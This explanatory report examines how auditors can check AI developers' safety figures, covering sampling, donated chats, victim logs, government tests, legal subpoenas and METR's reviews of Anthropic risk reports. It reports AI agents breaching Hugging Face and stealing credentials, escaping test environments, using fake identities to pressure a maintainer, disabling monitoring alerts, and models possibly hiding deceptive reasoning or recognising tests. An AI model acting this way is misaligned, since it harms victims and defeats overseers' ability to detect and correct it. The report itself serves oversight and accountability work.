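Changing the unit from messages to users also changes the effect of false alarms. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 800 million weekly users would each send about 22 messages a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, and its mistakes fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 0.2% of users every week. That is more than the 0.15% OpenAI reports, so OpenAI must either have a more accurate classifier or require more than one flagged message. Readers can't work out from the error rate for messages alone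 how many users a developer has counted by mistake.

Sharma and colleagues' results depend just as much on which conversations they include. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle have a moderate or severe risk, compared with below 1% of those about software development, which make up about 40% of all conversations. An overall rate would fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if its advice about marriages stayed the same. The rate for personal conversations is more useful to a parent or a therapist.

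Reports of relative improvement should also give the starting rate. OpenAI estimates that an update led to a 65% drop in the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult conversations about mental health. A reader can't tell whether the rate fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so some of the responses still counted as falling short may reflect disagreement among experts.

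### Facts that would make the figures checkable

A developer could publish the following for each statistic without revealing anything about an individual user:

- the dates of the sample, its size, and whether the developer sampled messages, conversations or users
- the share of all traffic that it left out, with a separate figure for each reason, including deleted chats, chats it never stored and groups below the minimum size
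- the exact definition or prompt that it gave the classifier, and the version of the model that applied it
- the number of flags and the matching totals of messages, conversations and users for the same period
- how many randomly chosen flagged conversations people read, and how many they confirmed
- how many unflagged conversations people read, how they chose them, and how many missed cases they found

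Some of this is already public. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts, and Tamkin and colleagues gave dates, sample sizes and sampling methods for each analysis. The last two items are harder for a developer that doesn't let anyone see users' messages, as in the ChatGPT study. It would have to test the classifier on other conversations, such as ones people have agreed to share, and say how they differ from the ones it counted. For Clio, Anthropic compromised by letting a small number of authorised staff read 200 conversations. For a behaviour as rare as those in OpenAI's crisis estimates, reviewers would need to read several hundred flagged conversations and probably several thousand others. Outsiders may eventually be able to confirm the counts using secure computation, which calculates results from data they can't read, but people would still have to judge whether the flags were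 right.

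## Comparing the report with records the developer does not control

Outsiders who can't check a developer's counts can sometimes find other evidence of the same behaviour. Users publish or donate their chats, organisations that AI agents have attacked keep logs, business customers store transcripts, researchers run their own tests, and staff talk to outsiders. People other than the developer choose what goes into these records, so an auditor still has to ask how each case came to be included.

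### Chats that users publish

ChatGPT users can create a link that lets anyone read a conversation, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that archives web pages, has saved many of the linked pages. *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (De Vynck and Merrill, Washington Post, November 2025) studied shared chats from June 2024 to August 2025. The Post downloaded 93,268 and analysed the 47,000 that were mainly in English. People sorted a random 500 by topic, and OpenAI's models sorted 2,000, including the same 500, using methods that OpenAI had published.

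In about 10% of the chats, people seemed to be discussing their emotions with ChatGPT. Gizmodo contrasted this with OpenAI's figure of fewer than 3% of messages. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of chats and the second is a share of messages.

The Post gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the 500 chats that people sorted. This covers the difference between the 500 and the 47,000, but not the difference between the 47,000 and all ChatGPT conversations, which could be much larger. A chat reached the Post only if its user made a link, the Archive saved the page, and Henk van Ess, an online researcher, included the page in a list he compiled. People probably share chats that amused, impressed or alarmed them, although OpenAI says some made theirs public by accident.

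Shared chats are better evidence that a behavior occurred. In one, ChatGPT told a user that a 2001 Pixar film disclosed a "corporate New World Order". OpenAI can't alter the Archive's copy, so this chat would refute a claim that ChatGPT never endorses conspiracy theories. It wouldn't show why ChatGPT gave this reply, since the page may omit earlier chats or settings that influenced it.

### Chats that users donate

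Researchers can also ask people to export their whole chat history and donate it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to do this. The donors, recruited through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, gave 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. Depending on the country, between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations scored 3 or below, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted as high-risk.

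They then gave the model what each user had disclosed in earlier chats, if anything. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe now looked high-risk. Advice on fasting, for example, may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone with an ulcer. A developer that rates replies one at a time could miss these failures.

The high-risk share also rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 did better in two of them. This gives reason to question claims that each new model gives safer health advice, but the scoring rule may explain part of the rise. If each reply has a 3% chance of a high-risk rating, the chance that a conversation contains one is 9% with three replies and 26% with ten. Newer models would therefore score worse if they held longer conversations, even if their individual replies were no riskier.

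The ratings also need checking. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, but was looking for the reasons behind ratings the model had already given. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as measures of risk because they don't know what happened to the users.

Donors also differ from other users. These donors did paid online tasks, and in India and Pakistan most were young men. Someone with very private chats might refuse to take part, or delete those chats before exporting the rest. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) offers some evidence on refusal. Researchers asked 767 established ChatGPT users for another kind of record, and 425 supplied it. Those who supplied it and those who didn't had used ChatGPT about equally, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But these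 users had already agreed to give their ChatGPT histories, so the comparison can't show how they differ from people who refuse at the start.

Researchers' own eligibility rules also exclude people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used conversation histories that 300 people had obtained through their rights under European data-protection law, and it required at least 100 conversations from each person. The median donor to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had 60 conversations, so the same rule would have excluded more than half of their donors.

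Other studies select people because they had bad experiences. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. This figure describes these conversations, which is useful for designing safeguards, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary users.

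### Logs of organisations that were attacked

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Hugging Face reported that a malicious dataset had exploited two flaws in its data-processing software. The attacker then took passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face said it didn't know which AI model was responsible.

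The disclosure is valuable because Hugging Face wrote it before it knew which developer would have to answer for the attack, so it couldn't have shaped its account to help or harm OpenAI. It also recorded details, such as the method of entry and the theft of credentials, that an auditor can compare with OpenAI's later report.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI had publicised their incidents as a stunt to show off powerful models. Hugging Face's disclosure is strong evidence that the attack happened, though OpenAI could still have described it in a flattering way.

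A victim can't see the agents' instructions, their reasoning or their attacks on anyone else. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the attack from OpenAI's side. Victims also report only the intrusions they detect, and they have reasons to play down their own weaknesses or stress how advanced the attacker was. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events but also wrote of "tens of thousands" of automated actions, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger figure. An auditor should start from the 17,000 and ask whether Hugging Face did not record the other actions or counted them differently.

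### Logs of business customers

A business customer may have a complete record of its own use. La Nación's article on the privacy of AI chats, *Tu jefe, las empresas tecnológicas y la policía pueden leer tus charlas*, notes that employers manage their staff's business accounts and that Anthropic lets some administrators view chats and files. If the developer keeps no transcripts, the customer's logs may be the only copy.

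Suppose a customer reads 300 randomly chosen agent runs from its logs and finds three cases that OpenAI would rate as serious. At the rate in the Astra card, 34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, 300 runs would contain about 0.19 cases, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 1,000. The customer could reasonably conclude that the published rate doesn't apply to its own work, but not that OpenAI had miscounted. The customer's tasks and permissions may differ from those in the simulation, and people reading full transcripts may notice things that a monitor misses.

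Customers who offer their logs to an auditor are also a self-selected group. A customer that has had a bad failure may be eager to talk, or its lawyers may forbid it from talking. An auditor should therefore choose which customers to approach and record how many refuse.

### Outsiders' tests

Researchers who test the public system themselves can choose the questions and publish every result. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, treated 52% of emergency cases as less urgent than they were. In another study, researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, 16 of them after a correct diagnosis. These tests have a known number of cases, and other researchers can repeat them as long as the developer hasn't changed the model. But the testers pick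 the cases, often ones where they expect problems, so the results don't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models with access that the public doesn't have. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

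In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

AISI has a full list of runs and a review of all of them, and readers of curated misuse reports have neither. A reader can therefore calculate that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort, so the usual margins of error would make the 21% look more precise than it is.

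Test conditions also limit what the figure means. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they could have solved the task as intended. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that their actions affected real people. The results show that Mythos 5 can behave this way without instructions to deceive, but not how often customers should expect it.

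AISI nearly missed the incident. It reviewed the runs only after its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that hadn't used Tor might have escaped notice, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask any outside tester that reports no incidents how it looked for them.

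### Statements by current and former staff

Staff and leaked documents can reveal what a developer knows but hasn't published. *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*, on the Russian site The Geek, summarises a New York Times report on internal OpenAI documents. According to the documents, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as life advice, nearly half of these concerned relationships and dealing with other people, and ChatGPT's advice on relationships sometimes intensified users' emotional reactions. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's figure of under 3% for emotional messages, since someone asking how to reply to a sister isn't necessarily working through their feelings. But the documents suggest that OpenAI had measured a risk that the under-3% figure didn't capture.

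People who speak out are also a selected group. Former employees may have left because they disagreed with the company, current ones may fear for their jobs, and both may know only their own team's work. Confidentiality agreements can keep the best-informed people silent. An auditor will usually learn more by asking a former employee whether a particular test was run and who received the results than by asking whether the company is safe. If the answer includes a date, the auditor can ask the developer for the records of that test.

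### Why agreement can mislead

When two records agree, an auditor should check whether they share a source of error. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's companion paper on the same donated chats, the mix of topics was close to the one OpenAI published. The researchers had sorted the chats using OpenAI's own topic definitions and an OpenAI model, so that the figures would be comparable. If that method misplaces a type of conversation, the error will appear in both studies. When the researchers grouped the chats without preset categories, they found uses that OpenAI's categories hide, such as translation between Urdu and English, which was the largest group of chats in Pakistan.

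Donated chats aren't fully independent records, because OpenAI's software produces the export. Anything OpenAI has deleted or doesn't include will be missing from both the donated history and OpenAI's own statistics. Suppose a developer and a donation study both find a failure rate of 2%, but both lack the 10% of chats that users deleted. If 20% of the deleted chats were failures, the true rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and comparing the two results would not reveal the error.

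A developer's own figures also sometimes disagree. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's study with Harvard put information seeking at 24% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025, while OpenAI's later monthly series, using the same classifier instructions, gives 18.3% for June 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figure of 22.0%, for chats from December 2022 to February 2026, falls between the two and could be cited in support of either.

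Records can also disagree because they cover different populations. Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* covers 41,961 conversations from 12,321 Americans who had linked their accounts to a tracking company. Compared with OpenAI's monthly series, the panel showed more requests for images and fewer for writing. OpenAI samples only consumer accounts for that series, so the auditor would have to reject the panel analyst's suggestion that it included requests sent by other companies' software. Another explanation might be, for example, that people who agree to tracking use ChatGPT differently from those who don't.

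### Estimating the incidents on neither list

The overlap between two lists of incidents can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a developer lists 40 incidents in which its agents misused a password, an outside group lists 25, and 5 incidents are on both. The developer found 5 of the outside group's 25, or 20%. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 40 are 20% of the total, which is therefore 200. In general:

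total = (developer's list × outside list) ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 60 different incidents (40 + 25 − 5), so about 140 would be on neither. With such a small overlap, this formula tends to overestimate, and with no overlap it gives no answer at all. The Chapman version corrects for this by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

total = (41 × 26) ÷ 6 − 1 = about 177

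One or two matches more or fewer would change the answer a lot.

| Incidents on both lists | Simple estimate | Chapman estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 266 |
| 5 | 200 | 177 |
| 7 | 143 | 132 |
| 10 | 100 | 96 |

With five matches, the 95% range around Chapman's estimate of 177 is roughly 70 to 280. An auditor could say with some confidence that the developer's list is far from complete, but could not say how many incidents are missing.

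The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI incidents probably break this assumption. The attack on Hugging Face would appear on almost anyone's list, while an agent that quietly reads a file it shouldn't may appear on none.

Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, 60 of them prominent. The developer finds 20 of the prominent ones and the outside group finds 15. If their searches are independent, about 5 of these will be on both lists. Of the other 940, the developer finds 20 and the outside group finds 10, probably with no overlap. The lists again contain 40 and 25 incidents with 5 in common, so the estimate is still 200 or 177 instead of 1,000. It is too low because almost all the overlap comes from the prominent incidents.

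The auditor can reduce this error by estimating prominent and obscure incidents separately. In this example, the estimate for prominent incidents is correct, at 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The two lists share no obscure incidents, and the Chapman version gives only 230 for them. An estimate based on no matches is little better than a guess, but it shows that most of the uncertainty is about obscure incidents. The auditor should also remove any case that one list copied from the other, since copying increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

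Other errors make the estimate too high. If the developer mainly lists incidents inside its company and the outside group mainly lists consumer chats, few incidents could be on both lists, however thorough they were. The estimate is also too high when the auditor fails to recognise that two entries describe the same incident. If seven incidents were on both lists but redacted names and dates hid two of the matches, the simple estimate would be 200 instead of 143.

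Outside reports are hardest to match with a developer's records when the harms are private. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, which could serve as an outside list, but the researchers keep the original accounts private to protect the people in them. An auditor would need both the researchers and the developer to share enough detail to tell whether a report and a flagged conversation describe the same event.

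## Evidence obtained by legal compulsion

Governments and courts can demand records that a developer would otherwise keep private. An attorney general can subpoena documents or testimony, a judge can order a company to give records to its opponent in a lawsuit, and a legislature can require regular reports. But the developer usually still gathers the evidence, and the public may never see it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

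At the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI about incidents involving its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".

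The state makes all its factual allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. The count comes from OpenAI, and the complaint's introduction doesn't define "lost control", date the 80 cases or explain how OpenAI counted them. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one loss of control or 700.

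The meaning of the figure 80 has already changed as people repeat it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office calling it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that left its test environment and did nothing else might count as a loss of control, but few people would call it a cyber incident. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) correctly notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

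The count also has no denominator. Eighty losses of control would be 1 in 125 if OpenAI had carried out 10,000 test runs, but 1 in 12,500 if it had carried out a million.

### What OpenAI had published by then

By November OpenAI had published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, commissioned an independent one and disclosed some further incidents. According to the complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI also reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This weakens the assurance readers could take from OpenAI's September statement that it had "universal monitoring" in place, because an agent might be able to switch off a monitor that covers every run.

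NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's position that the 80 cases exceed both what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. Anyone who relied on the published incidents would therefore have underestimated the total. The difference doesn't prove concealment, since OpenAI may still have been investigating some cases or thought the minor ones weren't worth publishing.

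The true number could be higher. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Since OpenAI needed a victim to tell it about hundreds of agents, it may well have missed less noticeable cases that had no victim to report them.

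The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents. If this is accurate, the state learned the total number of incidents but did not get a list of them, and OpenAI had curated much of the other material it supplied. The messages could describe all 80 cases or only a few, because one message may cover several incidents and some incidents may have affected nobody outside the company.

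OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including new safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which contradicts the charge of obstruction. The passages quoted by the Associated Press and NPR don't mention the count.

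Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. Without comparable counts from those companies, the figure of 80 isn't evidence that OpenAI is worse. But the objection doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

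No court has ruled on these claims. The state wants injunctions, repayment of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

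The next stage of the case may be more useful to an auditor than the complaint. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce the list of incidents and the records behind it. OpenAI can ask the court to keep trade secrets and security details under seal, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees any of those records.

Other states are seeking records. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes a letter in which several states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the July incident. Preservation is urgent because a later subpoena cannot recover deleted logs.

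### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Private litigants can also obtain transcripts. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They first asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, and the publishers accepted that number.

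OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that disclosing them would violate the privacy of users who weren't involved. It proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

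If OpenAI's percentage was right, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations were relevant. But OpenAI would have chosen the searches, so the publishers would have received a curated sample. They also would not have received the irrelevant conversations, which are needed to work out how common copying is. The court accepted that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

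The judges relied on three safeguards: the sample is a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI holds, OpenAI removes identifying details before handing it over, and a protective order limits what the recipients may do with what they receive. The protective order matters most to users whose chats could identify them even without a name. Lawyers and experts working on the case can read the conversations, but the public will see only what becomes part of the open court record.

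A random sample of 20 million conversations can reveal rare behaviour. Something that happens in one conversation in 100,000 should appear about 200 times. If reviewers could recognise every case and found none, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 6.7 million. Nobody can read that many conversations, so the experts will need programs to search them, and those programs will make the same kinds of errors as any other classifier.

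The sample doesn't cover agents inside OpenAI or business customers, and it ends before OpenAI released its current models. It probably also lacks conversations that users had deleted. Safety auditors can't use the data, because the protective order restricts it to the lawsuit. The order to produce the sample is still a useful precedent, because it shows that a court can make a developer hand over an unfiltered random sample despite privacy objections.

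### What statutes require developers to report

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reports of critical safety incidents and quarterly summaries on internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of OpenAI's 80 cases may therefore not have required a report unless someone was hurt.

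The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, though the office must publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027. Developers also publish their own safety frameworks and may remove trade secrets and security details from them. They must describe what kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the complete version for five years. Auditors can use those explanations to decide where to ask for more.

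New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state and creates an oversight office that will publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, in which someone outside both the company and the government will examine the evidence. California's SB 813 leaves hiring an auditor optional. An audit will help outside readers only if enough of the findings reach them.

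The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the public has no general right to read what they receive. The EU's separate law on online platforms, by contrast, provides for published audits and access for researchers.

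| Route | Who sees the evidence | What the public sees | What the developer can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's subpoena and suit | The Attorney General's staff, and later the court | The complaint and unsealed filings | Legally privileged material, and whatever it persuades a court to exclude |
| Copyright case | Lawyers and experts in the case | Evidence in the open court record | Identifying details and records outside the agreed sample |
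| SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | Edited safety frameworks, and yearly incident summaries from 2027 | Incidents below the legal threshold, and secrets in published documents |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's oversight office | Edited safety frameworks and the office's annual reports | Incidents outside the legal definition, and secrets in published documents |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The independent auditor | Whatever findings the law or the developer releases | Depends on the auditor's access |
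| EU powers | The Commission and experts it appoints | Mainly decisions that the Commission publishes | Records that the Commission doesn't request |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill dated July, would define incidents more broadly, listing "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt. But it doesn't define that phrase, so two companies could still count incidents differently. The bill would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and would bar either party from having a financial interest in the other.

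### Does mandatory reporting narrow the record?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to the 80 cases, since OpenAI gave the state a total that it hadn't given the public. Charnock and colleagues add that oversight can change behaviour, citing research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. They want developers to publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. The public would then have to trust those who see the details.

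The opposing argument is that companies will record less if their records can be used against them. OpenAI's count was used as an accusation in a lawsuit, and lawyers at other developers will have noticed. They could advise staff to investigate fewer odd runs, or to call an escape a "configuration error". A statutory threshold can also reduce recording without bad faith, because a company that builds its incident system around the legal definition may stop collecting cases that fall just short of it.

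Reporting only the number of incidents found rewards the less careful company. Suppose two developers each have 100 losses of control in a year. One reviews 80% of its test runs and reports 80, and the other reviews 10% and reports 10. Unless both also report the share of runs they reviewed, the second will look eight times safer.

This is a serious problem, but a better reporting rule can reduce it. As with drug trials, a law could require developers to register each large series of agent tests before it starts, keep the logs for a fixed period, and report how many runs they reviewed. A regulator could then compare the register with the logs and read some runs that nobody had flagged.

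Without such a rule, mandatory reporting will probably improve the evidence about severe incidents more than about minor ones. The victim of a severe attack may go public, as Hugging Face did, so omitting the attack from a report is risky. When an agent quietly uses the wrong password inside the company, the developer may hold the only record, and a law that requires only incident reports gives it little reason to look for more.

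## Agreeing terms for access to unpublished material

An auditor without legal powers can see unpublished material only if the developer agrees to show it. The two sides usually agree in a contract what the auditor may see and what it may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI published parts of their terms in October and November 2026, after evaluators and journalists questioned how much control the companies wanted over the findings.

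### Five degrees of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It helps to consider the three limits separately, because an auditor may learn less from two days with complete logs than from two months with fewer logs.

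The example of the hypothetical company whose agents misused a password shows how many more cases an auditor could see with each degree of access. Of the 100 cases within the scope of the company's report, the logs recorded 90, the monitor flagged 36, reviewers recognised 18, the author described 3 and the approvers approved 2.

| Access | What an outsider can check | Cases within reach |
|---|---|---|
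| Public report only | The arithmetic, and whether the report fits other records | 2 |
| Unredacted report and written questions | Whether the redactions hide anything important, and whether the company will commit itself to specific answers | 3, and any totals in the answers |
| Transcripts that the company selects | Whether staff described and rated those runs correctly | Up to 18, if it selects from the confirmed cases |
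| Supervised work on site | How the monitor works, and whether reviewers were right to dismiss flags | Up to 36, if the visit covers the flags |
| Access like an employee's | Whether the records are complete, by searching the logs and asking the staff who keep them | Up to 90, and the other 10 if the server kept its login records |

These are upper limits, since the auditor also has to find the cases in the time available.

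Giving auditors more access doesn't always give the public more information. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and kept its devices in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

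### What METR found in Anthropic's unpublished evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using unredacted text and written questions. The first was a pilot on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and similar models was very low but not negligible.

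For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR looked at how much was redacted, the stated reasons, the balance between commercial secrecy and the public interest, and whether the redactions affected any of its disagreements with the report.

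Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and how its internal research was going. METR found the cuts small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Only two kinds of removed detail mattered to its conclusions: estimates of how much the computing behind the models had grown, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold them, but could not verify the computing estimates itself.

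METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its own analysis depended on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive reasoning, since that may teach a model to leave such reasoning out. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

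Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who accepted the first answer would have repeated an error that Anthropic hadn't noticed. A good written question therefore covers what evidence the company checked.

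METR then tried to compare the checklist with what employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistency. If one in five knowledgeable employees could have contradicted an answer, interviewing one of them at random would have missed the contradiction 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would have missed it about 11% of the time. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so the real chances could be higher or lower.

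METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low. Its main criticism was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals, or recognise that it was in a test, without writing anything revealing, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than the company claimed. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Such revisions help readers of the report, but they also mean readers don't see some of its original faults. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original report and the expected revision, and it recommends the review of the original.

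In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted the alignment tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

The review of May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and therefore posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe that way. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so employees who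 put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer.

METR also saw the wording of the questionnaire. Staff learned from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, the company acknowledged that one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected it to correct this.

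METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion even though it found the evidence in the report inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. A lack of public reports is evidence only if the public has used the model for months. A model used only inside the company that developed it has no public record, so an auditor of internal runs would need much better evidence from the company.

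Anthropic made no redactions to the May review, but it had the right to veto publication. METR disclosed this and wants future agreements to give developers control only over redactions. If a developer can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones are a selected sample, like the drug trial results published in journals.

### Terms for reviewing four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, let it read the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, they also answered a detailed questionnaire. A questionnaire suits a review of several developers because a vague answer is easier to notice beside three full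 ones. But METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so its readers got little of this benefit.

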